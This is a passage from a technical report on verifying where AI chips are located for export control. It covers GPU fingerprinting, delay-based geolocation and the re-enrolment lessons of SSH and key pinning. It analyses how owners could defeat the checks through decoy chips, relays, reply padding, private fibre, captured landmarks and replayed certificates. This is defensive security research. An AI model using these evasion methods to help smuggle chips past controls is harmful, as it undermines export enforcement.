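In the improved version, one thread at a time from each of the GPU's processing units tries to reach the counter. The seed determines which thread this is and how long it waits before trying. Both choices vary between rounds and between units. The program warms up the GPU, runs many rounds and resynchronises the units at regular intervals. It then joins the numbers from all the units to form the fingerprint. Tee and Happel developed the program by trial and error, because Nvidia does not publish enough about its chips for them to predict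 what would work.

The researchers tested the method on 24 Nvidia H200s rented through a cloud marketplace. They ran the program ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in total. For each GPU and seed, they used eight runs as the enrolled record and the other two as later checks, and they combined the results from different ways of dividing the runs. They measured the distance between two fingerprints by adding up the differences between corresponding numbers, then matched each later run to the closest enrolled run with the same seed.

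| Runs used at the later check | Correct GPU identified | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One | 98.8% | 97.3% to 99.5% |
| Two, keeping the better match | 100% | 98.5% to 100% |

In a separate trial with 8 GPUs and 16 seeds, different seeds produced clearly different fingerprints.

The results are good evidence that GPUs of the same model differ in measurable ways. All 24 chips were H200s, a type that a verifier would want to track, and the matching method was simple enough that it was unlikely to rely on accidental features of the data.

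However, the task in this test was to identify which of 24 known GPUs had produced a fingerprint. A real verifier has to decide whether a reply came from one particular chip, when it could have come from a chip that nobody has enrolled. The closest-match method always picks an enrolled GPU, so it cannot reject an unknown decoy. To do that, the verifier needs a maximum distance beyond which a fingerprint fails. Tee and Happel show that fingerprints from the same GPU are generally closer together than fingerprints from different GPUs, but that runs on the same GPU occasionally vary a lot. They do not choose a limit or report how often one would reject genuine chips and accept decoys.

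An operator with 10,000 chips would have about 120 false alarms in every round of checks if the false alarm rate matched the 1.2% error rate for a single run. A repeat run would remove many of them. But the confidence interval for paired runs includes error rates up to 1.5%, so their perfect score does not show that false alarms would be rare enough for a large fleet.

### How many seeds a verifier has to store

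Because each seed should serve only once, the verifier needs a recorded answer for every future check. Weekly checks for five years would need 5 × 52 = 260 seeds. With eight runs of 2.9 seconds for each, enrolment would take:

260 × 8 × 2.9 = 6,032 seconds, or about 100 minutes per chip

An enrolment time of 100 minutes is manageable, because a factory could enrol many chips at the same time and 100 minutes is a tiny part of a chip's working life. The figure assumes that paired runs at a later check use the same seed, as they did in the experiment. A verifier who wanted a new seed for each run would need 520 seeds and about 200 minutes.

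If the verifier uses the same seed twice, the owner can send a slightly altered copy of the first answer as the second without running the test again. This makes the second timing unreliable, so the verifier should time only the first run, or send both requests together and time the complete response.

Keeping the stored seeds and answers secret is a bigger problem. Anyone who obtains them can load them onto a decoy, which can then pass every future check by looking up the reply. With factory enrolment, the maker can keep this list from the buyer. With unattended enrolment, the owner's computers handle every seed and answer, so the owner can copy the list as the verifier creates it. The decoy would not need the 2.9 seconds, and the time saved is enough for a signal to reach anywhere on Earth and return.

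The race test therefore does not work with strict trust on first use. It needs enrolment at the factory or under an inspector who controls the computers involved. When the seeds run out, a new batch of answers recorded on the owner's premises could also be copied unless somebody supervised the recording.

### Why a slow computation hides distance

The length of the test also makes its timing weaker evidence of location. An owner who ran the test 1% faster would save 29 milliseconds, which could hide a move of about 2,900 kilometres, more than the straight-line distance from Singapore to Hong Kong.

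Tee and Happel give the running time as about 2.9 seconds and name two ways to shorten it, a more efficient program and a higher clock speed. To limit a hidden move to 100 kilometres, the verifier would have to know the shortest possible running time to within 1 millisecond, or about 0.03%. The verifier also has to allow for ordinary variation in running time, but Tee and Happel publish no figure for it.

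A shorter test would reduce the problem proportionally. If a run took 29 milliseconds, a 1% saving would hide only about 29 kilometres. But Tee and Happel use repeated rounds, among other methods, to reduce noise, and they report accuracy only for the full-length test. Nobody has published how short the test could be and still identify GPUs reliably.

If the owner has copied the chip's key, a verifier cannot avoid the problem by using that key for the timed reply and running the fingerprint test separately without a strict time limit. A decoy at the approved site could sign the quick replies while the real chip, far away, computed the fingerprints, and both tests would pass, as in a mix-and-match attack. The fingerprint can show where the chip is only if it is part of the timed reply.

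### Alpay and Alpay's latency map

Alpay and Alpay fingerprint a GPU by how long its processing units wait for data from memory. Some units have a longer path to a given part of memory than others. Their program lets one unit at a time fetch data and counts the clock cycles each fetch takes. This produces a latency map, a table of waiting times for each processing unit and each part of memory tested.

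The method is meant for customers who rent a GPU and want to check what the provider has supplied. It needs no special access and no key from the manufacturer. The customer turns the measurements into a small certificate, which another party can check without a GPU.

To test stability, Alpay and Alpay ran an Nvidia RTX 5090 at full load for six hours and recorded 358 maps, about one a minute. The waiting time for a typical processing unit varied by 0.09 clock cycles, or 0.025% of the average wait. Every map was almost perfectly correlated with the first. Stability under load is important for AI chips because an owner would not want to stop work for every check.

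They then compared the RTX 5090 with an RTX PRO 6000. After removing differences in the overall level and spread of the waiting times, they used a simple classifier to identify which chip each processing unit's measurements came from, and it was right 100% of the time.

But these two chips are different products. The RTX 5090 has 170 active processing units and the RTX PRO 6000 has 188, and their memory caches also differ in size. A verifier could tell them apart by counting the units. Some of the difference between their maps could come from their designs rather than from small manufacturing variations. A smuggler would naturally choose a decoy of the same model. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that they have not shown the method can separate chips of the same model, and they cite earlier research on that question.

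In the same month, Faruk Alpay and a different co-author, Başaran, reported a small test of this kind in *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (2026), which compared two Nvidia L40 data centre GPUs. The GPUs' average waiting times were almost the same, at 277.5 and 277.8 cycles, but the patterns across their processing units were clearly different. A classifier again told the chips apart 100% of the time.

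Alpay and Başaran suggest two causes. One is ordinary manufacturing variation. The other is that different chips can have different processing units switched off, since the L40's full design has 144 units and each finished chip uses 142. The two GPUs also ran in different servers with different driver software, so the chips were not the only difference between the tests. The result shows that two chips of the same model can have distinct maps, but a sample of two is too small to estimate how often chips in a large fleet would look alike.

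The L40 experiment also showed a problem with enrolling an idle chip. The average waiting time for each processing unit hardly changed during an hour at full load, but finer details did. A program trained to recognise individual units on an idle GPU identified only 8.5% of them correctly under load. After training on measurements made under load, it identified 91.4%. The program distinguished units within one GPU, not one GPU from another, so these figures are not error rates for chip identity. They suggest that a verifier should record the baseline under the same conditions as the later checks, or use only the features that load leaves unchanged.

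### Checking the model without identifying the chip

A latency map can also show what class of chip is present. Alpay and Alpay tested this on three generations of Nvidia data centre GPUs by fetching data from across each GPU's main memory without using its cache.

| GPU | Processing units | Pattern in the waiting times |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 80 | One group, with no division |
| H200 | 132 | Two groups of 66, with an extra wait of 31 cycles between them |
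| B200 | 148 | Two groups of 74, with an extra wait of 30 cycles between them |

The patterns match the way Nvidia built the chips. The B200, for example, has two pieces of silicon in one package, and data takes longer to cross from one to the other. The extra delay is more than 300 times the normal variation that Alpay and Alpay measured on the RTX 5090, so it is easy to detect. A verifier could use this to catch an owner who had replaced a B200 with an older GPU, but not one who had replaced it with another B200.

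Monfared and colleagues also identify the model of a GPU, using tiny rounding differences in its arithmetic. They combine this with timed puzzles that test whether a GPU is doing the work it is supposed to do. Some puzzles need many parallel calculations, some need a long series of steps that the GPU must do one after another, and others use the GPU's specialised matrix circuits. Another test stores a large block of random data in the GPU's own memory and later requires a calculation that depends on it. If the owner has moved the data out to make room for other work, the reply takes longer.

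These puzzles make it difficult to hand the work to an ordinary processor or a different type of GPU. But Monfared and colleagues accept that another GPU of the same model could solve them instead, which is what a decoy would do. Their method monitors how a GPU is being used and would need a separate proof of identity to support a location check.

### Does the fingerprint stop a relay?

Alpay and Alpay describe a case in which a controlled GPU forwards a challenge to a permitted machine elsewhere, which replies in time. They argue that the fingerprint "closes that gap", because the permitted machine cannot reproduce the enrolled GPU's latency map.

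The permitted machine in their example is what this report calls a decoy, because it answers the challenge itself. The argument would work against this decoy if the timed reply contained the fingerprint, but in their experiments the reply did not contain it. The network probes measured the delay to an open port on the host (the server that contains the GPU), while the GPU produced its latency map in a separate process. A host can answer such probes without involving its GPU.

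An owner could therefore leave an ordinary server at the approved address and move the GPU to another country. The server would respond quickly to the network probes, and the GPU would produce the correct latency map from its new location. The certificate's hashes reveal later edits, but they cannot show that the two results came from the same place. Rezabek and colleagues' mix-and-match attack exploits the same kind of weakness.

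The certificate also doesn't prevent someone from reusing old measurements. Its published formula includes hashes of the program, its settings and the results, along with details of the device, but no random number from the verifier. A customer who runs the program knows when it ran, but a regulator who receives a certificate from a chip's owner doesn't, and the owner could have saved it before moving the chip. The owner might also write software that reports the stored map with a little random variation added.

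A better design would send the GPU an unpredictable challenge and time the reply that carries the fingerprint. An ordinary server could then no longer answer in the GPU's place. A relay could still forward the challenge to the real GPU and return the correct answer, so the verifier would have to notice the extra delay. One full scan of the B200 took about 2.5 seconds, so this design would have nearly the same timing problem as Tee and Happel's test.

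### Conditions that the experiments did not cover

Ageing is one of the largest unknowns. *Extending Silicon Lifetime* (2025), a review of how to make circuits last longer, reports that gradual wear makes PUFs less reliable. The longest of the recent GPU stability tests lasted six hours, while weekly checks might continue for five years. If fingerprints drift slowly, a verifier might be able to update the baseline after each successful check, but this would also give a patient owner a chance to change the baseline in small steps.

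The effect of temperature has had little testing either. The RTX 5090 stayed at about 62°C in the six-hour run, and the L40 was at 63°C under load. *Exploring Delay-Based PUFs for Energy-Efficient Low-Overhead Security of Wearable Devices* (2026) simulated changes in temperature and supply voltage for three small PUF circuits and found error rates between 1.3% and 2.4%. Those circuits exist only to provide an identity, whereas a GPU's fingerprint is a side effect of hardware that Nvidia built for other purposes. Tee and Happel suggest recording fingerprints at a range of temperatures or correcting for temperature, either of which would make enrolment more work.

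They also list transport and switching the power off and on as conditions that still need testing. Under factory enrolment, every chip goes through both before its first check at a data centre. If transport alone changed the fingerprint, many genuine chips could fail that first check.

A larger trial would need many more chips of the same model. The 24 H200s provide 276 pairs to compare, but a registry of 100,000 chips would contain about 5 billion. The verifier knows which chip should be answering, so it does not have to compare every pair. However, it does need to know how likely an owner with thousands of chips would be to find one that resembles another closely enough to serve as a decoy. Unpredictable seeds should make this harder, because the two chips would have to give similar answers to challenges the owner had not seen.

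An owner might also build a simulation of the chip. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) describes how attackers have done this with other PUFs. They collect challenges and responses, train a machine-learning model on them and use it to predict responses to new challenges. The paper recommends that researchers report both the model's accuracy and how many examples an attacker needs to reach it.

Simulation is a particularly serious threat for AI chips because the owner can collect as many examples as they like. Tee and Happel have published their program, and an owner could run it with new seeds for months before moving the chip. At 2.9 seconds a run, one GPU could produce almost 30,000 examples a day. But a successful simulation would also have to produce each answer within the time limit, which may be difficult for a race that depends on tiny differences in timing. Tee and Happel call for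 repeated attempts to break the test, preferably with help from people who know how the GPUs work internally. They have not published a simulation attack or an estimate of how many examples one would need.

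## Experiments on measuring location by network delay

After a verifier knows which chip is answering, it still has to estimate the chip's location from the network delays. Researchers have worked on this for more than twenty years, mainly to find web servers and to check where cloud companies keep data, so most of the evidence comes from ordinary computers. The few detailed measurements on AI chips did not involve an owner who was trying to cheat.

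### From delays to a region on the map

Besides keeping the area where the landmarks' circles overlap, a verifier can look for the single point that fits the delays best.

*VerLoc* (Kohls and Diaz, 2021) uses both methods to locate the computers of Nym, a network that hides who is communicating with whom. Each computer acts as a landmark for others, and some may be dishonest. To estimate a computer's location, the software starts with a guess and compares the guess's distance from each landmark with the distance estimated from the delay. It then moves the guess step by step until the mismatch is as small as possible.

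To check which country a computer is in, the software finds the area where the circles overlap. It lays a grid over this area, scores each grid point by how well it fits the delays, and adds up the scores in each country. A claim passes if it names the country with the highest total.

An owner who delays replies only makes the circles bigger, so the true location stays inside their overlap. But the owner can pull a best-fit point towards a false location by delaying replies to some landmarks more than others. A verifier who wants to keep chips out of a forbidden country should therefore rely on the overlap, even though a single point looks more precise.

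### How landmarks calibrate against each other

Circles based on the speed of light in fibre are usually much too large, because signals take detours and equipment adds delay. Landmarks can correct for this because their locations are known, so they can exchange messages with each other and record which delays go with which distances.

*BFT-PoLoc* (Sheng, Sevani and colleagues, 2024) plots these measurements for each landmark, with delay on the horizontal axis and distance on the vertical axis. It then draws a line over the top of the points, never letting it slope downwards. For any delay, the line gives the greatest distance from which a reply has arrived within that time. In the paper's example, replies that took 30 milliseconds came from between about 400 and 1,500 kilometres away. The fibre limit for 30 milliseconds is 3,000 kilometres, so calibration roughly halves the radius of the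 circle.

Sheng and colleagues measure precision by uncertainty, which they define as the greatest distance between a computer's claimed location and any location the delays allow. With 450 landmarks, their method kept uncertainty below 1,000 kilometres for about 95% of honest computers. The figure was about 85% for an older method that fits a straight line to each landmark's measurements, and 67% for the fibre limit alone.

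However, a calibrated circle depends on past measurements rather than physics, so a chip with a better connection than any of the landmarks could be outside its own circle. Sheng and colleagues prove that a dishonest computer cannot be further from its claimed location than the uncertainty, but the proof assumes that the line never underestimates a distance. They found that their first version could underestimate distances because it used only servers within 2,000 kilometres of a landmark, which excluded some faraway servers with unusually fast connections. They added those servers, some as far as 3,500 kilometres away.

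An implementation outline from IAPS adapts this method to AI chips, but draws the line above about 95% of the points instead of all of them. This makes the circles smaller, but treats about one in twenty of the measured connections as impossibly fast. If a chip has such a connection, the method could miss that it is in a forbidden country or reject a correctly declared site.

### Accuracy on ordinary computers

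Kohls and Diaz first tested VerLoc in a simulation of 1,000 honest computers in fifteen European countries, most of them with at least 80 landmarks each. The median error was 103 kilometres, and the software identified the right country 92% of the time. They then used measurements from 943 European computers on the live Nym network, taking the fastest of 200 messages for each pair. The median error fell to 60 kilometres, and using 40 landmarks instead of 80 changed it by less than half a kilometre.

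The average error on the live network was much higher, at 178 kilometres, because a minority of the results were far off. Some of those results may have been right, since operators had entered their own locations and Kohls and Diaz used the centre of the named town as the true position.

VerLoc also gives each result a confidence score, which is the share of its measurements that imply a plausible signal speed. About two thirds of the live computers scored above the threshold, and their median error was 55 kilometres, compared with 256 kilometres for the rest. A verifier could use the score to decide which results to check further.

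Sheng and colleagues tested their system on 450 computers in and around the United States. The computers belonged to RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of measurement devices that volunteers host. The table shows how many of the 450 the system could locate within a given uncertainty.

| Landmarks | Uncertainty below 100 km | Uncertainty below 1,000 km |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | about 20% | about 80% |
| 37 | about 25% | about 85% |
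| 450 | about 45% | about 95% |

The experiments also included 206 computers in Canada, Mexico, Cuba and Puerto Rico that falsely claimed to be in the mainland United States. Every false claim had an uncertainty above 1,000 kilometres, so a threshold at that level caught all of them. But with 450 landmarks, the same threshold rejected 5% of the honest computers. Raising the threshold to 1,500 kilometres reduced this to 2%, but caught only 90% of the false claims.

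A 5% error rate would put 500 of 10,000 honest AI chips under suspicion. Repeating the test would not clear many of them, because Sheng and colleagues trace the remaining errors to poor connections between internet providers, which would probably still be poor the next day. To clear the rest, the verifier would need to use a landmark on a better-connected network or send an inspector.

A margin of 1,000 kilometres is also less useful in other places, such as Seoul, which is about 50 kilometres from North Korea. In its outline, IAPS estimates that export controls need a precision of tens to low hundreds of kilometres, and it recommends especially dense landmarks near the borders between South and North Korea and between Taiwan and China.

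### Measurements on rented AI chips

Alpay and Alpay published the most detailed location tests on AI chips and combined them with the GPU fingerprints described earlier. They made three sets of measurements on rented GPU servers.

| Run | Landmarks that gave usable results | Radius of the smallest circle | Reported distance from the claimed site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early run, claimed site in Sofia | 30 of 48 | 3,168 km | None given |
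| V100 | 167 | 298 km | Within 270 km |
| B200 | 168 of 169 | 79 km | Within 44 km |

The early run could place the server only on a continental scale. The measured delays were tested against the claimed site, Sofia, and ten decoys, or false locations. They ruled out nine of the ten decoys but did not rule out Reykjavik. Alpay and Alpay write that the run ruled out nine of eleven decoys, but the eleven sites in their table include Sofia.

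To rule out Reykjavik, Alpay and Alpay used records of which company ran the server's network and where its traffic joined a large content network. These records also pointed to Bulgaria. But IAPS considers location evidence from internet addresses and similar records insecure, and cites a demonstration in which a researcher defeated such a check for less than $120.

The choice of decoys also limits what the early run can show about export controls. The list includes Tokyo, Singapore and New York, but no city in China or Russia. Moscow is less than 2,000 kilometres from Sofia, so it would have been a much harder test than Sydney.

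The later runs were far more precise because they used RIPE Atlas probes, some close to the servers. The probe nearest the B200 got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which puts the server within 79 kilometres of that probe. This is the firmest result of the three runs because it depends only on the probe's position and the speed of light in fibre. The figure of 44 kilometres appears to be the distance between the best estimate and the site the provider declared. This figure shows that the measurements are consistent with the provider's claim, but not that anyone confirmed the claim independently.

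One of the 169 probes reported a reply in less than a millisecond even though its registered position was far away. Alpay and Alpay concluded that the registered position was wrong and discarded the result. The true location should be inside every circle, so a single misplaced landmark can leave no overlap at all. A verifier needs either landmarks whose positions it has checked or a method that tolerates a few bad ones.

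These runs timed the server, not the GPU, so they do not include the time a chip would need to prove its identity. With a fingerprint test like the one from Tee and Happel, that time would be far longer than the network delay. Kohls and Diaz suggest a faster method for ordinary computers. The landmark and the computer agree on a secret beforehand, and each reply contains a short code computed from the secret and a fresh random number. If computing the code always takes about the same time, the verifier can subtract that time from the measured delay.

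For an AI chip, the secret would have to stay inside the GPU. According to IAPS's outline, most GPUs cannot run the exchange with the landmarks on their own, so the server's ordinary processor has to handle it. If that processor had the secret, it could still answer after the owner removed the GPU. The outline therefore allows the processor to pass on messages the GPU has signed, but not to create them.

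Published accounts of other tests on AI chips give less detail. Transformer reports a successful demonstration of delay-based checks on Nvidia H100s. Avellar and Grunewald call this prototype "rudimentary" and give no figures for its accuracy. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a planned trial that would have outside specialists attack the system and would also test whether it detects an unauthorised move.

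### Landmarks close to the chip

The V100 and B200 results show how much a nearby landmark matters. Alpay and Alpay had almost the same number of probes for each chip, but the smallest circle around the V100 had nearly four times the radius of the B200's because the closest usable probe was further away. IAPS's 2024 paper also mentions newer methods with a median error below 10 kilometres where landmark coverage is excellent.

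The number of landmarks a verifier needs depends on what it is trying to show. AI Frontiers reports that fewer than 500 could give good accuracy worldwide. IAPS estimates that several dozen are needed for the easier task of showing that chips are outside restricted countries. For that task, one well-placed landmark in each important data centre region is more useful than many distant ones.

The direction of the landmarks also matters, because errors from landmarks on one side all push the estimate the same way, instead of tending to cancel out. In VerLoc's simulation, 95% of the failed checks in Spain involved computers whose landmarks were all on one side, compared with about 20% in Romania, which has neighbours in more directions.

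*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that a landmark very close to the chip could give very high precision, and that the landmark could be a specially protected device. A round trip of 0.1 milliseconds would place a chip within 10 kilometres of the landmark. But a landmark in the owner's building is only useful if the verifier knows that nobody has moved it. The verifier therefore still has to locate one device, which is a smaller problem than locating thousands of chips.

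### The Japan and China case study

IAPS's examples of a chip in Tokyo and a chip resold to Shanghai are invented, but they use real average delays between data centres in those cities and Osaka. The measurements did not involve an AI chip. The table compares the distance limits these delays give with the actual distances.

| Chip's location | Average one-way delay to Osaka | Maximum distance from Osaka | Actual distance from Osaka |
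|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 4.665 ms | 933 km | about 400 km |
| Shanghai | 24.24 ms | 4,848 km | about 1,360 km |

The limit for the Tokyo chip does not quite rule out North Korea, but IAPS thinks a reply from there in under 5 milliseconds is extremely unlikely because the country has poor internet connections. The Shanghai chip's circle also includes all of Japan, so a chip in Tokyo with a very slow connection would give the same result, and the long delay does not prove that anyone smuggled the chip.

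In this case, the error also varies between routes. The limit is about 2.3 times the real distance for Tokyo and about 3.6 times for Shanghai, even though the landmark is the same. Calibration would make both circles smaller, but it converts a given delay to the same distance wherever the reply comes from, so it cannot correct for a detour that affects only one site.

### Why delay is a poor ruler

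The route between Seoul and Shanghai is the most extreme example of a slow route in IAPS's data. The cities are less than 900 kilometres apart, so a round trip through a straight fibre would take under 9 milliseconds, but the average round trip takes about 356. That delay gives an upper limit on distance of 35,600 kilometres. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 kilometres apart, so the measurement cannot rule out any location.

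Comparing delays with a baseline avoids converting them to distances, but one distant landmark is still not enough. Suppose the verifier enrols a chip in Bratislava using only a landmark in Seoul, and the owner then moves the chip to Shanghai. The average delay would rise from about 349 milliseconds to 356, or 2%. The verifier might need a larger tolerance than that on such a long, indirect route to avoid false alarms. A second landmark in Vienna, near Bratislava, would clearly reveal the move, because its delay would rise from a few milliseconds to far more.

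A slow route also leaves a lot of spare delay. Light in a perfectly straight fibre could travel to the opposite side of the Earth and back in about 200 milliseconds, so an owner with a baseline of 356 milliseconds and an excellent private connection could in principle move the chip almost anywhere and delay its replies to match the baseline.

### Added delay

IAPS reports that Gill and colleagues (2010) used padding to move a computer's apparent location by up to 1,000 kilometres with a 74% chance of avoiding detection. Shorter moves were harder to detect. IAPS concludes from this that to fake a particular location reliably, an owner would probably need to keep the chip within a few hundred kilometres of that location.

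An owner can easily delay every reply by the same amount, but this mostly enlarges the region where the chip could be. An owner with a chip in South Africa could add enough delay to make Canada possible, but the region would then be suspiciously large. To fake a location in Canada convincingly, the owner would have to add a different delay for each landmark, which requires knowing where the landmarks are. IAPS considers this feasible for a determined state.

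VerLoc's simulations show why even careful padding often fails. A false location is usually closer to some landmarks than the computer's real location is. The owner cannot speed up replies to those landmarks, so they arrive too late to match the claimed location. When 50 of the 1,000 computers were dishonest, between a third and half of the false claims succeeded if the software did not check confidence scores, and none succeeded if it did. But Kohls and Diaz placed the false locations at random in other European countries, and they warn that an owner would have a better chance with a false location just across a border.

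IAPS's outline argues that padding and proxy servers cannot defeat a location check, because extra delay only widens the region where the chip could be. This is correct if the verifier treats a wide region as a failed check, but not if it accepts any region that includes the declared site, since padding can always make the region large enough to include it.

An honest baseline makes padding harder, because the added delay can raise an alarm, and after a move the owner has to match the old delay for every landmark. An owner who pads from enrolment avoids this problem, so the verifier still needs strict time limits and landmarks close to the declared site. A chip registry also helps, because the owner then needs chips registered near the place where they will secretly run.

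A relay also adds delay. Sheng and colleagues tested a similar setup with eight computers in Europe and South America that connected through virtual private network (VPN) servers in the United States, so that their traffic appeared to come from there. The uncertainty in location was at least 5,000 kilometres without the VPN and rose to more than 9,000 kilometres in the worst cases with it. Two of the South American computers replied so slowly that the system rejected them. This shows that a relay across an ocean is easy to detect. But a relay in Gdansk for a chip in Kaliningrad, about 100 kilometres away, might add only a millisecond, and none of the published tests covers such a short distance.

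### Private fibre

To make a chip look closer than it is, an owner needs a faster connection than the verifier expects, and the most practical option is private fibre. IAPS quotes Gondree and Peterson (2013), who acknowledge that their location method works only if remote sites do not have private connections much better than the public internet. According to IAPS, most other studies made the same assumption without stating it, and as of 2024 none had calculated how much delay an owner could remove.

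The Osaka example illustrates the possible gain. An ordinary round trip from Shanghai to Osaka takes about 48 milliseconds. Even a perfectly straight fibre would need 13.6 milliseconds, which is longer than the 9.33 milliseconds from Tokyo, so the owner could not reproduce a Tokyo baseline from Shanghai. With a measured round trip of 13.6 milliseconds, the fibre limit would still include Shanghai.

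Calibration would be less reliable. Suppose the Osaka landmark's calibration line had the same ratio as the American example, in which 30 milliseconds corresponded to a maximum of 1,500 kilometres. The line would convert 13.6 milliseconds into a maximum of 680 kilometres and wrongly rule out China. If a chip's owner can afford private fibre, the verifier should therefore use the physical limit to clear the chip, and use calibrated distances only to choose which chips to investigate.

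The cost is unlikely to stop a large smuggling operation. IAPS based its estimate for the line from Kaliningrad to Gdansk on a monthly price of $100 to $1,500 per mile. At those rates, a line of 1,360 kilometres would cost about $85,000 to $1.3 million a month. If 10,000 chips shared it, that would be about $8 to $130 per chip a month, though undersea cable might be more expensive.

A baseline makes it somewhat harder to use private fibre to hide a chip's move. The owner must match or beat the old delay to every landmark, rather than just stay within the distance limit. How far the chip can be moved undetected depends on the spare delay in the original route.

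IAPS proposes placing landmarks where they connect directly to data centre fibre, with as little equipment in between as possible. Ordinary replies then take close to the shortest possible time, which leaves less delay for a private line to remove. IAPS also suggests tracing the route messages take and comparing it with the records of internet providers and exchanges. The comparison could reveal an unexpected detour, though an owner who runs the private line also controls how its equipment responds to a trace.

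### Captured landmarks

An attacker who controls a landmark can report a delay shorter than physics allows, which a chip's owner cannot do. IAPS reports that Jiang and colleagues (2021) moved an apparent location by about 700 kilometres by manipulating a third of the landmarks. The danger is greatest where the attacker can physically reach the server. Landmarks inside China, for example, would improve precision nearby but would be easier for Chinese agencies to attack.

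VerLoc and BFT-PoLoc are both designed to tolerate dishonest landmarks. In simulation, when 20% of the computers were dishonest, VerLoc accepted no false locations but wrongly rejected 23 honest computers. At 30%, it accepted 3 of 300 false locations and rejected 105 honest computers. Sheng and colleagues report that BFT-PoLoc can withstand up to 2% dishonest landmarks with an error rate of 12%.

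The gap is partly due to the systems' different guarantees. VerLoc accepts a location if enough measurements agree with it, so honest landmarks can outvote dishonest ones. BFT-PoLoc provides a firm limit on distance, which a single false short delay could invalidate. It therefore discards some of the tightest limits in every direction, since a dishonest landmark would fake those. However, the discarded limits also include the most useful measurements from nearby honest landmarks.

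Sheng and colleagues think their system might tolerate 10% if the verifier ignored a 60-degree slice around the direction of greatest uncertainty. For AI chips, this would be unsafe if the forbidden country were in that slice. A regulator might not need such a high tolerance, because it could run its own landmarks. Nym and the systems Sheng and colleagues had in mind rely instead on computers anyone can operate.

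A baseline makes an attack using a captured landmark harder if the verifier checks delays to several landmarks. With a distance limit alone, one captured landmark that reports a very short delay can make a smuggled chip appear close enough, and long delays to the honest landmarks do not contradict it. With a baseline, the attacker can make the captured landmark repeat the old delay, but the chip must also match its old delay to each honest landmark. If the attacker controlled the captured landmark before enrolment, its part of the baseline is worthless.

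A captured landmark could also cast suspicion on honest owners by reporting delays that are too long. Stored baselines would help the verifier notice this, because the reported delays to that landmark would change for many unrelated chips at once, while their delays to other landmarks would not.

To make capture less likely, IAPS recommends locked racks and servers that can run only the location software. Its outline also uses attestation to prove that each landmark is running the approved program. Landmarks can also check each other. In a simulation with 100 landmarks, Sheng and colleagues looked for delays that did not fit the overall pattern, including when only 30% to 60% of the possible pairs had been measured. They identified dishonest landmarks more accurately when more pairs had been measured and fewer landmarks were dishonest.

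## Innocent changes in long-running systems, and the need to enrol again

A baseline that is accurate on the first day may be wrong a year later even if the chip has never moved. Internet providers change routes, data centres replace equipment, and chips break or change owners. Each time, the verifier must decide whether the change is innocent and whether to store a new baseline. Verifiers can draw on the experience of SSH users, who have faced the same decision since 1995, and of web browsers, which faced it later.

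### How people respond when SSH keys change

Innocent changes are common in SSH, because a server usually gets a new key when an administrator reinstalls it. In *SSH Key Management Challenges and Requirements*, Ylonen (2019) estimates that an organisation with 100,000 servers easily reinstalls 2,000 of them every day. At that rate, a server gets a new key every 50 days on average, and nearly all warnings about changed keys are false alarms.

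Most users seem to ignore the warnings. Gutmann (2011), in *Do Users Verify SSH Keys?*, planned to test whether people would notice a false key that closely resembled the real one. Gutmann first asked support staff at two large organisations how many users had contacted them to check a changed key. The staff could not remember or find a single case in several years, so Gutmann dropped the experiment because the rate of checking could not fall any lower. Some users may have checked keys without contacting support. But Ylonen, who invented SSH, reports the same behaviour from work with large companies, and Neef and Wisiol (2022) describe manual checking as error-prone and often skipped.

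An organisation can instead set SSH to refuse any changed key. Ylonen warns that this can lock staff out of reinstalled servers and interrupt the business, so a strict rule is hard to keep when innocent changes are frequent.

Gutmann also describes an attack tool that made the user's software treat a changed key as one it had never seen, so the user got only the mild message for a first connection instead of the serious warning. A chip owner could try something similar by registering a moved chip as a new one. If the maker has certified each chip's key, the verifier will recognise the chip and can apply the stricter rules for a change.

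Warnings can work when somebody has the time and information to check them. The LWN reader zdzichu (2023), commenting on *Garrett*, describes how one company responded when GitHub, a site where programmers store code, replaced its SSH key. The first developer to see the warning disconnected and reported it. Other staff checked the new key against GitHub's public announcement and sent instructions to the whole company. This is a single anecdote, but a chip verifier could likewise send warnings to staff whose job is to investigate them, whereas an SSH user mostly wants the warning to go away.

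### What Perspectives adds

Wendlandt and colleagues designed their Perspectives system to give SSH users better evidence about a changed key. The system's notaries each keep a dated history of the keys a server has presented. The user's software queries several notaries to check how many are receiving the new key from the server and how long they have received it without a break. In one example policy, the user gets an ordinary warning if three quarters of the notaries have received the new key for at least a day, and a much more severe warning otherwise.

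Keeping the histories takes little computing power. In tests of Perspectives by Wendlandt and colleagues, one server running at half its capacity could check about 8.4 million keys a day. A register of a million chips would therefore be easy to maintain, although each location check involves more work than fetching a key. Even so, Perspectives was not widely adopted, and by 2019 Ylonen had not come across any organisation that used it.

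Time is less useful as evidence for chips than for server keys. Wendlandt and colleagues consider an attacker who controls the server's own internet connection. Every notary then sees the same false key, and the user is safe only if the software requires a key that has lasted longer than the attack. That may be reasonable if attacks are short, but a chip's owner controls the site's connection permanently and can keep up false delays for as long as the verifier waits. If a new baseline has lasted a month, it is unlikely to be the result of a temporary fault, but the delays are no less likely to be false.

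The method for protecting old records is more useful. Each notary sends copies of its history to other servers. These servers accept new entries, but if the notary later sends a changed version of an old entry, they keep both versions. A regulator and a chip maker could use this method to hold copies of the same baselines, so that neither could change them unnoticed.

### Why browsers dropped public key pinning

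Public key pinning was an attempt to use remembered keys on the web. A website told each visiting browser to accept only certain keys from the site for a set period. The browser stored this instruction, called a pin, and relied on it to protect later visits. Google had championed the idea, according to The Register's *RIP HPKP* (2017), but Palmer (2017), in *Intent To Deprecate And Remove*, announced that Chrome would drop it. Keeler (2019), in *intent to unship*, announced the same for Firefox.

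Chrome for Developers' *Deprecations and Removals in Chrome 67* gives three reasons for deprecating HTTP public key pinning: very few websites used it, it could cut off access to a site, and it allowed "hostile pinning". An administrator who pinned a key and then lost it would lock out returning visitors until the pin expired. In hostile pinning, an attacker who briefly controlled a website could pin a false key, so that browsers would reject the real site after its owner recovered it. Ristic (2016), in *Is HTTP Public Key Pinning dead?*, wanted the standard to succeed but feared that it was too difficult and dangerous to use. Chrome recommended a replacement partly because its configuration errors were easier to recover from.

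Both risks apply to chips. If a mismatch permanently disables a chip, one network upgrade could shut down an honest data centre. The temporary execution leases that Rajaraman and colleagues propose are safer. A thief or dishonest seller could also carry out the equivalent of hostile pinning by enrolling a chip with false delays, which would make its next owner look like a smuggler.

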